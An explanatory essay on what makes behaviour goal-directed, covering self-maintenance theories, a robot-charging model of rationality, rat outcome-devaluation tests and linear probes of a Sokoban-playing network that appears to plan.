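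Hill and colleagues define goals without referring to minds, partly to keep empirical questions open. Birds might build nests by following a few simple rules, or they might need memory and learning. If the definition required beliefs and desires, whether nest-building has a goal would depend on the mechanism behind it, even before anyone had studied it.

Hill and colleagues also discuss a difficulty that Matthen and Levy raised in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body, so anyone who infers goals from behaviour seems forced to say that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents. It attacks the body because it cannot tell certain molecules on the body's own cells from signs of infection.

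The argument shows that things without minds can have standards of success, but it doesn't show that only living things can. A robot watchman with a worn gauge leaves its post too late, and "too late" seems to apply to the robot as much as to the clot. On the self-maintenance view, one reason to treat them differently is that a clot that forms too late can kill the body that makes the platelets, while a robot that leaves too late leaves its owner needing a technician.

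### Goals as temporary attractors

Staying in existence is a general goal, while most actions have narrower ones, such as opening a fridge. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to connect the two. They start from habits, which maintain themselves because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next one easier. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But a large web of habits that depend on one another can hold together or fall apart, and on their account an agent's goals serve the upkeep of this web as well as of its body.

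Barandiaran and Rama describe each goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points and to return to after a small disturbance. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. But the marble has no goal, and they acknowledge that being an attractor is not enough to make a state a goal. If whatever state a system ended up in counted as its goal, it could never fail, and the main goal of every animal would be to die. Goals also fade once an agent achieves them. Someone who has had enough to drink is no longer drawn to the fridge, whereas the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl.

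Barandiaran and Rama therefore make the attractors temporary. In their picture, the ball rolls on an elastic blanket, and its weight changes the slopes that guide it. When it reaches a hollow, the blanket changes shape and a new hollow forms elsewhere. The goal is a feature of this changing landscape, and nothing inside the agent has to represent it. The agent is the whole organisation that shapes the blanket, not the ball. Barandiaran and Rama give no equations, so their account describes what goals might be but is not yet a model that one could run.

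Goals also nest as means and ends. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. She needs both, but each could be in several places. She looks for the drink in the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding it at a café, then finds the glass by the kitchen sink. Failing to find the drink in the fridge rules out only one means of getting it. If every source failed, she would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to feel at ease among her friends, which was part of why she wanted the drink. These ends serve broader ones, and eventually the upkeep of the whole web of habits.

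For behaviour to be goal-directed in this sense, the goal has to shape it from start to finish. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking towards it, but does bend down to pick it up. The agent must also compensate for disturbances and get round obstacles. Success must lead to further activity, and failure to a sensible new attempt or to giving up in a way that affects what the agent does next.

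The watchman does quite well by these standards, except when somebody unplugs its charger. An engineer could program it to look for another charger and, if that failed, to call a technician. Barandiaran and Rama would still say that the goal was not the watchman's own, because they present their requirements as necessary but not sufficient. They argue that a robot that halts when it finishes a task may only be following instructions and be indifferent to what an observer considers success. So no improvement in the watchman's behaviour alone could satisfy them.

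Barandiaran and Rama's main case study is an error that babies make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the baby finds it each time. Then the adult hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby searches in A again. Barandiaran and Rama interpret this as a conflict between two attractors, one left by the repeated movements towards A and one that depends on a short-term memory of the toy at B. They count the failed search as goal-directed partly because babies change course if someone moves the box they are heading for, and look at the adult more after searching in the wrong place.

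The case shows how the account would describe a mistake, but it is weak evidence that goals depend on self-maintenance. The explanation based on competing memories comes from earlier work by the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, and it would work equally well for a robot that had those two memories but did not need to maintain itself.

### Simulated agents that change their preferences

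Di Paolo and Iizuka wanted to model how an agent comes to have a new goal, and they first built an example of how not to do it. Their simulated agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. An external signal of 0 made it catch circles and avoid diamonds, and a signal of 1 made it do the reverse. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the external signal with a small oscillating circuit, whose output depended on its own rhythm and on what the agent's sensors detected. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes diamonds, and an observer might have called it capricious.

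In a loose sense it was setting its own goals. But Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could just as well have been in another room, operating the agent by remote control. They make the same complaint about theories that explain behaviour by internal drives, because a system does not determine itself if one part of it controls the rest.

In a better model, they argue, new goals come from the way neural activity and behaviour constrain each other, and no component has the job of choosing them. The agent also alternates between commitment, when distractions hardly affect it, and openness, when a small event can draw it into something new. Robots evolved to reach a target usually lack this openness and keep hovering around the target.

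Their second agent was a simulated wheeled robot that could approach either of two lights, A and B. Each neuron in its network had two preferred ranges of firing rate, one for each light. When a neuron's firing rate fell outside both ranges, its connections changed until the rate returned to one of them. Artificial evolution selected agents that could approach either light, without favouring one, while their neurons stayed in the range for that light.

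Di Paolo and Iizuka then showed the agent both lights at once, 100 times in a row, in random positions. No part of its network was dedicated to choosing between them. The agent approached B for the first 25 presentations, A for about the next 35, and then switched again. To measure its commitment, they took its state at particular moments and tested which light it would have approached had the lights been elsewhere. At presentation 20 it would have gone to B in almost any arrangement, but at presentation 25, around the first switch, its choice depended on where the lights were.

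Di Paolo and Iizuka do not claim that this agent was autonomous. They had fixed the firing ranges themselves, and the lights mattered to the agent only because the selection procedure had made them matter. Its body and most of its network were not precarious. They suggest that a closer model would let the ranges develop through the agent's own history and would tie its behaviour to its needs as tightly as foraging is tied to metabolism. Walter's tortoises did what proponents of the drives view said such machines could do, but proponents of the self-maintenance view have only partial models to cite here.

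### Different senses of "goal"

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. When they describe a tadpole developing into a frog, the goal is an endpoint that the process reliably reaches. In debates about animal minds, a goal is something that an animal represents and acts on. Evolutionary biologists also write as if organisms wanted whatever their behaviour evolved to achieve. For example, they may say that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring raised instead, but this describes the behaviour's evolutionary function, not a bee's mental state.

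Okasha doubts that processes with reliable endpoints have anything important in common, which is a problem for any theory that applies one notion of a goal to bacteria, babies and party guests. Knowing how a tadpole develops doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its way home. We may group the two together only because both remind us of a person trying to do something. If such processes do share a feature, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner representation of the endpoint, which is much closer to McFarland's condition than to self-maintenance.

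A defender of self-maintenance could reply that these processes work differently but share a role, since each helps to maintain the organism that carries it out, as hearts and livers do. But this reply changes the list of things to be explained, because the traditional list that Okasha examines includes man-made devices such as engines, which the self-maintenance view leaves out. The reply also does not show that representation is irrelevant. A bacterium might have goals of its own because it maintains itself and still represent none of them, whereas Shakey represented goals that belonged to its designers.

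### Animals that sacrifice themselves

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If a goal must help maintain the agent that has it, defending the hive does not seem to be the bee's own goal. Hill and colleagues accept that not every goal is a survival goal, and mention that one could appeal to the colony's survival instead. On this view, the colony is the self-maintaining system and the bee is part of it, as a platelet is part of a body.

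The reply also distinguishes the bee from an infected ant that Okasha describes. A parasite called the liver fluke makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant doesn't need the fluke that depends on it, so the two do not form a larger system that maintains itself, and the climb serves only the fluke.

However, this reply assigns the goal of defending the hive to the colony rather than the bee. It also doesn't explain Pacific salmon, which swim upriver, spawn and die without belonging to a colony. Natural selection explains the salmon's behaviour, because their offspring inherit the tendency, but Barandiaran and Rama want to base goals on an agent's present organisation, not its ancestry. Their account suggests another reply, because it includes an agent's web of habits in what the agent maintains. A firefighter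 who enters a burning building may be acting to remain the person she is. This is less plausible for a salmon, and even the firefighter may be killed and so lose the habits that her action was supposed to preserve.

### A robot that rebuilt its own parts

The view need not exclude machines forever. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that an autonomous system has to build itself at some level, and that a designer could create the conditions for one to form. A robot watchman that replaced its worn wheels with new ones from a cupboard would be a doubtful case, because the wheels would last without it. A watchman whose parts broke down constantly, and which had to gather material and energy to remake them, would have a much stronger claim to having goals of its own. If its battery went flat, it would start to fall apart, so it could have its own reasons to leave an intruder and recharge, whatever its owner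 preferred.

*Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* (Froese and Di Paolo, 2008) discusses a stricter condition set by Alvaro Moreno's research group in San Sebastián. The group argues that because robots consist of inert parts, somebody outside always has to supply more of the design than the robot can. Molecules, by contrast, are active and can combine to produce new kinds of activity. The group concludes that only a system with a complex chemistry could be autonomous in the way living things are.

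Froese and Di Paolo reply that this may be true of metabolism, but metabolism is only one way for a system to maintain itself. The activity of a nervous system might sustain an organisation of its own, which metabolism supports but does not control in detail. Di Paolo and Iizuka had left open whether that is possible in a system that does not physically build itself.

Evolutionary robotics also faces a practical obstacle, because the experimenter decides what counts as an agent before selection begins. The agent can therefore hardly be said to have established its own boundaries. Froese and Di Paolo suggest selecting for a medium in which agents might form, instead of selecting among ready-made agents. They tried this in a simulation, but the result did not meet all their criteria for a system that constitutes itself.

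## Whether saving energy is the rational choice

Whether it is rational for a robot to save energy depends on what "rational" means and on how quickly the robot's work loses its value. Saving energy seems sensible because a robot can't work without it, but in some conditions a robot does better by working until its battery is flat. People who disagree about what sent the watchman to its charger mostly assume that going there was sensible.

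### Kacelnik's three standards

In 2006 the Oxford zoologist Alex Kacelnik pointed out that philosophers, economists and biologists judge rationality by different standards.

Philosophers and psychologists ask whether an agent reached its decision by sound reasoning. A reactive agent like the watchman can't meet this standard because it doesn't reason, though its designer may have reasoned soundly about burglars and batteries.

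Economists ask whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another, whatever produced them. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, a condition called transitivity. Adding an option that the agent doesn't take should not change its choice among the others. A reactive agent can meet this standard. In any one situation, the cue-deficit watchman compares products of cue and deficit, so its preferences are transitive. If 42 is more than 40 and 40 is more than 36, then 42 is more than 36.

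But consistency is a weak standard. A robot that always preferred patrolling to charging, and charging to standing still, would be consistent even though its battery would soon run out. And because some utility function fits any behaviour, the standard can rule behaviour out only if someone defines the options beforehand.

Biologists judge behaviour by whether it maximises fitness, which is roughly how well an animal's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. They consider the conditions in which the behaviour evolved, so a moth that circles a street lamp to exhaustion may still have a rational rule for steering at night. This standard doesn't depend on how the animal makes its choices, so a reactive animal can meet it as well as a reasoning one. Robots have no offspring, so they need a different standard. In his thesis, Wawerla judges a robot's decisions by its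 economic success.

Kacelnik and two colleagues argued that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour, and Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) endorse this conclusion in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*. The robot that always prefers patrolling shows why consistency is not sufficient. The reason it is not necessary is harder to see. The energy problem comes first because it has an exact answer.

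### Work that loses value by the second

Wawerla and Vaughan modelled a robot that travels between a charger and a place of work. A second of work is worth one point at the start, and its value is multiplied by β for every second that passes. With β = 0.9997 the value halves about every 38 minutes, and with β = 0.99 it halves every 69 seconds. They give geological observations from Mars as an example of work that can wait a day or two, and the rescue of trapped miners as an example of urgent work.

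The robot has to decide at what charge level to stop working. Work done now is always worth more than the same work done later, so a robot that leaves for the charger with charge to spare wastes some of its most valuable time. If it leaves with too little for the trip, it uses that charge on driving and still doesn't arrive. The only sensible choices are therefore to stop with exactly enough charge to reach the charger or to work until none is left.

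Which of these is better depends on β. In their simulations, the robot charges at 2 amperes and uses 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, and each trip takes about 85 seconds. Suppose it charges for 1,000 seconds, which stores 2,000 ampere-seconds. The trips out and back use 340 of these, and the remaining 1,660 power 415 seconds of work. A full cycle of charging, travelling and working therefore lasts 1,585 seconds.

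Call the reward from the first period of work *R*. A robot that always returns earns *R*, then *R* × β^1585, then *R* × β^3170, and so on for ever, which adds up to

*R* ÷ (1 − β^1585).

A robot that runs flat works only once, but it can spend the 170 ampere-seconds for the trip home on another 42.5 seconds of work. It earns

*R* × (1 − β^457.5) ÷ (1 − β^415).

| β | Value of work halves every | Always returning | Running flat |
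|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 38 minutes | 2.64 × *R* | 1.10 × *R* |
| 0.9983 | 7 minutes | 1.072 × *R* | 1.068 × *R* |
| 0.99 | 69 seconds | 1.000 × *R* | 1.005 × *R* |

When work keeps its value for a long time, the robot that returns earns more than twice as much as the one that runs flat. At 0.9983 the two earn almost the same, and at 0.99 the one that runs flat earns more, because anything earned in a second cycle is worth almost nothing.

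The fixed charging time makes the win at 0.99 look too narrow to matter. When a robot charges for 1,000 seconds and then drives for 85, a second of work is worth about 54,000 times less by the time it starts than it was at the beginning, so the robot should have left much sooner. If each robot charges for the time that best suits its plan, the one that returns charges for about 250 seconds and earns 1.15 points over its whole life, while the one that runs flat charges for about 166 seconds and earns 2.67. The robot that protects its battery therefore gives up more than half of what it could have earned.

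Wawerla and Vaughan calculated that, if the robot also adjusts its charging time to each β, the better policy changes at β = 0.9979, where the value of work halves about every five and a half minutes. They then ran both policies in a simulated office with one charger and one place of work, for values of β from 0.985 to 0.9999. The better policy changed close to the predicted value.

Protecting energy therefore does not by itself show that a robot is rational. Someone who watched one robot drive home and another run out of energy while working could not tell which had chosen well without knowing how fast the work was losing value.

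### Was the watchman right to leave?

The watchman in the story did not have enough charge for both the chase and the trip home. Whether it should have gone home depends on what the owner stood to lose. If the intruder would take £5,000 worth of goods and a technician charges £200 to revive a flat robot, the robot should have chased him. In the model, however, a robot that runs flat never works again. Even then, the chase is the better choice if the burglary would cost more than all the robot's later work is worth.

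On a quiet night, by contrast, the cue-deficit watchman looks too cautious. It leaves its post at 28 per cent charge although it needs only 12 per cent to get home. Under the model, it should spend the other 16 on patrol. Some reserve is reasonable. Wawerla and Vaughan had to give their simulated robot a little spare charge because its trips varied by up to 6 seconds. A building with people and furniture in the way might justify more, but a reserve of 16 points is larger than the 12 points the trip itself takes.

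Whether saving energy is rational depends on β, a number set from outside the robot. Wawerla and Vaughan say that the task, the owner or a market sets β, and that an owner can adjust it to tune the robot's behaviour. They also say that a rational robot and its owner are indifferent to how long the robot lasts, which they regard as a key difference between robots and animals. This fits the self-maintenance view, which holds that a robot has nothing of its own to lose.

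The contrast with animals is too sharp, however, because survival does not always come first for animals either. Natural selection favours long lives only as far as they lead to more descendants. Pacific salmon that die after spawning follow something like the policy of running flat, and this is rational by the biologists' standard if a salmon that held back would leave fewer offspring over its life. The salmon and the robot differ in where the standard of rationality comes from.

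In the model, the value of work falls by the same factor every second, so the comparison between returning to the charger and running flat comes out the same after every cycle. A designer could therefore do the calculation once, find that returning is better, and give the watchman, the simplest robot in the story, a single rule: go to the charger when the battery reaches 12 per cent. As long as the charger stays where it is and β doesn't change, no planner could choose a better moment to leave. The robot would be optimal by the owner's standard, although the designer did all the reasoning in advance.

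### How long to charge

A robot also has to decide when to leave the charger. Wawerla and Vaughan show that it can be a mistake for the robot to fill its battery every time, though designers generally assume it should.

Suppose a robot has only one job to do. It works at twice the current at which it charges, so an extra second at the charger gives it enough energy for another half-second of work. It then starts the job one second later and finishes one and a half seconds later, giving up a second when work is worth most for a second and a half when work is worth least. Charging longer is worthwhile until a second of work at the end is worth only two-thirds as much as one at the beginning.

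With β = 0.9997, the value of work takes 1,351 seconds to fall to two-thirds of its initial level. The robot should therefore work for 1,351 seconds. To do that and drive both ways, it has to charge for 2,873 seconds. The best charging time in the simulation was 2,880 seconds.

(Another of their examples contains a slip. For β = 0.97 and a trip of 85 seconds they give a best charging time of 86.6 seconds, which would not even pay for the trips out and back. Their formula gives about 197 seconds. The printed figure follows from a trip of 30 seconds.)

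If the robot has to keep returning to work, a long charge delays the current cycle and every later one, so the best charging time is shorter. No simple formula gives this time, but a robot can calculate the result for every charging time its fuel gauge can distinguish, which took fewer than 3,000 calculations in this case. The model predicts a best time of 1,219 seconds, and the simulation gave 1,170. Filling the simulated battery takes 5,040 seconds, so the robot should leave when the battery is only about a quarter full. By the model's formula, a robot that waited for a full battery each time would earn about 413 points in total instead of 751.

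The reactive approach may still work, because a designer can build in the right charging time just as easily as the right moment to leave work. But Wawerla and Vaughan find it difficult to see how the cue-deficit rule, which already ignores what the robot loses by switching, would handle work whose value declines over time. Neither the deficit nor the cue contains information about β. An engineer could adjust the strength of the drive to work until the robot did well at one value of β, but would have to adjust it again for another.

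### Preferences that go round in a circle

So far the agent's options have stayed the same from one decision to the next. Animals' options vary from place to place, and when options vary, a rule that gains as much as possible can break the economists' conditions.

In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show that a forager that gains food as fast as it can may make choices that look irrational. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, from the University of Bristol, explains the result with fruit. If an individual prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, we still can't tell whether it should prefer the orange to the apple, because each fruit takes a different time to handle.

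An invented example shows how handling time can produce circular preferences. An orange gives 60 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, a banana gives 90 and takes 3, and an apple gives 120 and takes 6. Each of three valleys has a different pair of these fruits, which grow in clumps containing one piece of each. The animal eats one piece from each clump, a rival takes the other, and the animal moves on to find the next clump. Clumps with bananas take 2 minutes to find, while the rarer clumps of oranges and apples take 20. The animal's energy gain per minute is the energy in the fruit it eats divided by the time it spends searching and eating.

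| Choice | Search time | Energy per minute | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange or banana | 2 minutes | 60 ÷ 3 = 20, or 90 ÷ 5 = 18 | Orange |
| Banana or apple | 2 minutes | 90 ÷ 5 = 18, or 120 ÷ 8 = 15 | Banana |
| Apple or orange | 20 minutes | 120 ÷ 26 = 4.6, or 60 ÷ 21 = 2.9 | Apple |

The animal prefers oranges to bananas, bananas to apples, and apples to oranges. An animal that ranked the three fruits consistently would get less food in at least one of the valleys. A slow meal means missing other meals when the next clump is close, but a few extra minutes of eating make little difference when it is far away. An economist who saw only these three choices would miss this and call the animal irrational.

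The rational choice between two options can also depend on whether a third is available. The University of Bristol's example is a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose she has ten months before her loan runs out. House A takes two months and earns £20,000, and house B takes ten and earns £60,000. If only these two are for sale, she should buy B. If house C, which takes eight months and earns £45,000, then comes on the market, she should buy A first, because A and C together earn £65,000 in ten months.

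Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an option can also matter because it insures an animal against a run of bad luck, even while the animal is choosing something else. Suppose that a chase usually takes 3 per cent of the watchman robot's charge but occasionally takes 8. If the robot has 18 per cent left and needs 12 per cent to reach its charger, a long chase would strand it, so it may do best to go home. If the owner installs a spare charger near the window, the robot can safely give chase. On most nights it will still have enough charge afterwards to return to its usual charger, so the spare will have changed its decision without being used.

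The cue-deficit rule would make the robot leave the intruder sooner when a spare charger is nearby, even though the charger makes it safer to stay. A nearby charger has a strong cue, say 0.8, so the drive to recharge exceeds the drive to deal with the intruder as soon as the energy deficit passes 50. By following the rule perfectly, the robot would abandon the intruder with half its charge left.

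### Whether these choices are really inconsistent

An economist could reply that the animal in the valleys was never inconsistent. It chose between an orange and a banana when the next meal was 2 minutes away, and later between an orange and an apple when the next meal was 20 minutes away. An orange with the next meal 2 minutes away is a different option from an orange with the next meal 20 minutes away, so a full enough description of the options removes the circle in its preferences. Likewise, an animal that prefers a safe meal when it is well fed and a gamble when it is starving has not contradicted itself.

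The reply is correct, but it makes consistency much harder to test. If a researcher can add details to the options until the choices fit, no animal will ever fail the test. The added details have to be ones she can measure or control separately.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), from Kacelnik's group, describes how starlings chose between food sources. Adding a poor option to a pair changed how the birds chose between the original two, an effect other researchers had taken as a sign of irrationality. But starlings have to learn their options by repeated experience, and birds that have learned about different options can differ in state, such as how hungry they are. The effect appeared only when those differences were present. An experimenter therefore has to control for hunger before concluding that animals choose inconsistently,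 though the result doesn't show that they are always consistent.

This is an encouraging result for a reactive agent. Its internal variables are supposed to change its choices, so we should expect those choices to look contradictory to an observer who ignores the variables.

### Rules that suit the place where they evolved

Some animal choices look bad even when we account for hunger and search time. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) concentrate on two explanations in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*

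Natural selection acts on how well a rule performs, and several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved. Suppose one bird eats whatever is sweetest and another eats whatever contains the most energy. In a wood where the sweetest berries also contain the most energy, the two birds eat the same things, so neither has an advantage. In a laboratory that offers saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy, the first bird may starve by following a rule that worked well enough in the wood.

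The other explanation is that the researchers were wrong about what is optimal because they worked it out for too simple a setting. A bird that leaves a good feeder every few minutes to check a poor one wastes time if the feeders never change. But food sources in the wild do change, and a bird that never checked would miss the change.

Both explanations are easy to offer after the fact. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that choices that look irrational can be adaptive, but it leaves to future studies whether such biases also operate in wild populations and how much they affect fitness. Until someone measures this, the claim that the monkeys' choices are "biologically rational" remains a hypothesis.

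Researchers can evolve simulated agents in one environment and test them in another, as the cognitive scientist Anil Seth did in *The ecology of action selection* (2007). His simplest agents lived among traps and two kinds of food, with three items of each food in a small area. Artificial evolution shaped their controllers, and their choices arose from several loosely connected processes that linked sensing to movement, as one would expect from the drives view.

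Seth used other evolved agents to study the matching law, which psychologists have found in many animals. An animal that obeys it divides its choices in proportion to the rewards it gets from each source. This can be a poor policy. If one feeder gives food on 70 per cent of visits and another on 30 per cent, an animal that always uses the better feeder is rewarded on 70 per cent of its visits. An animal that splits its visits 70:30 in favour of the better feeder is rewarded on 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

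The best choice can change when animals forage together. Suppose one patch supplies 70 items of food an hour, another supplies 30, and ten animals share them. If all ten go to the richer patch, each gets 7 items an hour and the food in the other patch goes to waste. If seven go to the richer patch and three to the poorer, each gets 10, and none could do better by moving. Ecologists call this the ideal free distribution. The animals can reach it on average if each spends 70 per cent of its time in the richer patch, the same division that looks foolish in an animal on its own.

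Seth (2002), in *Competitive foraging, decision making, and the ecological rationality of the matching law*, explored whether a single simple rule could explain both patterns. In his simulations, agents that had evolved alone tended to concentrate on the better food. Agents that had evolved among competitors divided their choices, and kept doing so when he tested them alone, even though they got less food that way. The same rule was close to optimal among competitors but not when the agents were alone.

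This supports the explanation from side effects, since Seth knew where his agents had evolved, but it can't establish that pigeons or people match because their ancestors competed for food. Matching may also lose less reward than the example with two feeders suggests. Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, simulated matching across a wide range of choices and found that it earned a high or nearly optimal reward after a single evaluation of the options. If an animal matched for that reason, a history of competition would not be needed to explain its behavior.

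## Tests that could tell a represented goal from interacting drives

Moving the charger can reveal a difference between two watchman robots that behave alike in the original building. In that building, the cue-deficit watchman leaves a quiet post when its battery falls below 28 per cent. Suppose another watchman, the planner, stores a charged battery as a goal. It estimates the charge needed to reach the charger, adds a reserve of 16 percentage points for delays, and leaves when its battery falls to that total. The trip uses 12 per cent of the battery's capacity, so the planner also leaves at 28 per cent.

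Then someone moves the charger to a distant wing. The trip now takes 30 per cent of the battery, and the charger's cue at the post drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The product for work is still 36, so the cue-deficit watchman would leave only at an energy deficit above 180. It can never reach that deficit, so it patrols until its battery is flat. The planner leaves at 46 per cent because the trip uses more charge.

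| Charger's cue at the post | Charge the trip uses | Cue-deficit watchman leaves at | Planner leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 55% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 10%, too late to arrive | 36% |
| 0.2 | 30% | Never | 46% |

As the charger moves away, the robot run by drives leaves later and the planner leaves earlier. A tester can therefore compare them without knowing how strong the drives are or how large a reserve the planner keeps. Moving the charger closer, as in the first row, works just as well and avoids stranding a robot.

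The planner needs a chance to learn the charger's new location, or it will drive to the old one and run out of power there. In a fair test, both robots would first make one trip to the new location. In McFarland's terms, the test is meant to distinguish a goal-seeking system from a goal-directed one.

### Making a rat's food unattractive

Psychologists have a similar test for animals. The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson argued that an action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal believes the action will do and on how much the animal values that outcome now. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of this research, puts both criteria in measurable terms. The action must change when its causal relationship to its consequences changes, and also when the value of those consequences changes.

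To test the causal criterion, an experimenter can start giving a rat food just as often whether or not it presses a lever. A rat that was pressing to get food should then press less, because pressing no longer affects how often food comes.

The test for value is called outcome devaluation. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, described two experiments with hungry rats. The design had three stages:

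1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned, because the experimenters paired eating it with an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others came to dislike the free food instead.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others. Every rat had been made ill and disliked one of its foods, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

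The test works only because no food came in the last stage. If pressing had produced the disliked food, the rats could have learned from that experience to stop pressing. Since no rat had ever got the disliked food by pressing the lever, a rat that pressed less had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad.

The cue-deficit rule doesn't combine them. Suppose a rat's hunger is 50 and the lever has a cue of 0.8, so the product for pressing is 40. At the test after the illness, the rat is just as hungry and the lever looks the same, so the product is still 40. A rat that followed the rule would therefore press as before.

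The same test would work on the watchman. A technician could take the robot to a workshop, where a charger of the usual kind overheats its battery, and then return it to its post. If the robot had a represented goal of a healthy battery, it should be reluctant to use its own charger, whereas the cue-deficit watchman would use it as usual.

Feeding the rats until they were full would be a weaker test, because the cue-deficit rule also predicts that a less hungry animal will press less. But the rule implies that pressing should fall as soon as hunger does, and this did not always happen. When experimenters trained hungry rats to press for food and then tested them when they were well fed, the rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food while well fed. They apparently had to learn from experience what the food was worth in that state.

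*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to this part of the brain, which handles taste, did not affect how rats learned to press a lever or pull a chain for food pellets or a carbohydrate solution. The experimenters then devalued one outcome by letting the rats eat or drink their fill of it. This had less effect on the rats with damage, but only in a test where no food came. When food was present, they could presumably taste that they had had enough of it, whereas without it they had to rely on memory. This is some evidence that something identifiable in the brain carries the food's value, which is part of what McFarland asks for.

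### Habits

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to find that rats pass the devaluation test after moderate training but fail it after extensive training. An overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever for food it no longer wants. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the pressing regardless of the food's current value. So whether a represented goal guides an action can depend on how often the animal has done it, even if the action looks the same throughout.

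It is less clear how reliably practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people. More recently, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presented a task that is supposed to succeed where such attempts failed.

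Researchers usually infer a habit when an animal or person keeps working for a reward after it has been devalued. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a little chocolate and still wants more will go on working for it, and may be doing so for the sake of the goal. Continuing to work after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than stopping is of goal-directed action.

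### Tests that the designer foresaw

Passing the moved-charger test is weak evidence of a represented goal, because a designer who knows the test in advance can prepare the robot for it. Suppose the watchman's designer programs it to add 26 to the product for recharging whenever the charger's cue is below 0.3. With the charger in the distant wing, the robot now leaves when 0.2 times its energy deficit, plus 26, exceeds 36. It therefore sets off when the deficit passes 50, with half its charge left, and arrives with 20 per cent to spare. The robot passes the test, although it still only compares two numbers.

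The addition doesn't help with changes the designer didn't think of. Suppose the charger is back in its old place but the owner has laid a thick carpet, and the trip now takes 30 per cent of the battery. The charger's cue is still 0.5, so the patched robot leaves at 28 per cent and stops just short of the charger. A planner that had learned how much battery the trip now takes would leave at 46 per cent. The designer could add another line for carpets, but the tester could then try another change that the patch doesn't cover, such as a heavy trailer.

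A pass is therefore evidence of a represented goal only if nobody built or trained the robot for that change. Suppose a tester records after each change whether the robot leaves earlier, later or at the same charge as before, and only one of these is right. Suppose also that a planner is right nine times in ten, while a robot with drives tuned for the old building is right by luck one time in three. The planner is then 2.7 times as likely to pass each test and about 143 times as likely to pass five in a row. If the designer foresaw all five changes, both robots would do equally well, so the passes would not distinguish them.

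The calculation only works if the changes are independent. Moving the charger to five different places is one kind of change, since a single extra rule could handle all of them. A new floor, a locked door, an ageing battery and a trailer would be a much better set.

The rats do fairly well by this standard. Natural selection may well have prepared them to avoid a food that made them ill, but it can't have prepared them for levers, and no experimenter had trained them to stop pressing after an illness. But a moved charger is nothing new to a neural network trained in thousands of simulated buildings, so a tester would have to know what the training covered before choosing a test. *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a practical reason to take this trouble: we want to understand goal-directed behaviour partly to predict what a system will do in conditions unlike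 those it has met.

### A network that learned to plan

Researchers can also look inside an agent, which is easier with a neural network than with a rat. They have done this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

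*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for good results but given neither a simulator of the game nor a planning procedure. The paper reports that the network nevertheless solved more puzzles when forced to do extra computation. One would expect this of a planner, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might also benefit from more time.

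Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plans themselves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Each of their network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board. They guessed that these numbers record two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact can be one of the four directions or "never".

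To check the guess, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple programs trained to read a network's activity. For each of the five values, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers for a square by a different set of 32 weights and adds up the results. Its answer is the value with the highest total. With only 160 weights, a probe can't solve much of the puzzle itself. Probes given the network's activity predicted the network's future moves far better than probes given only the board.

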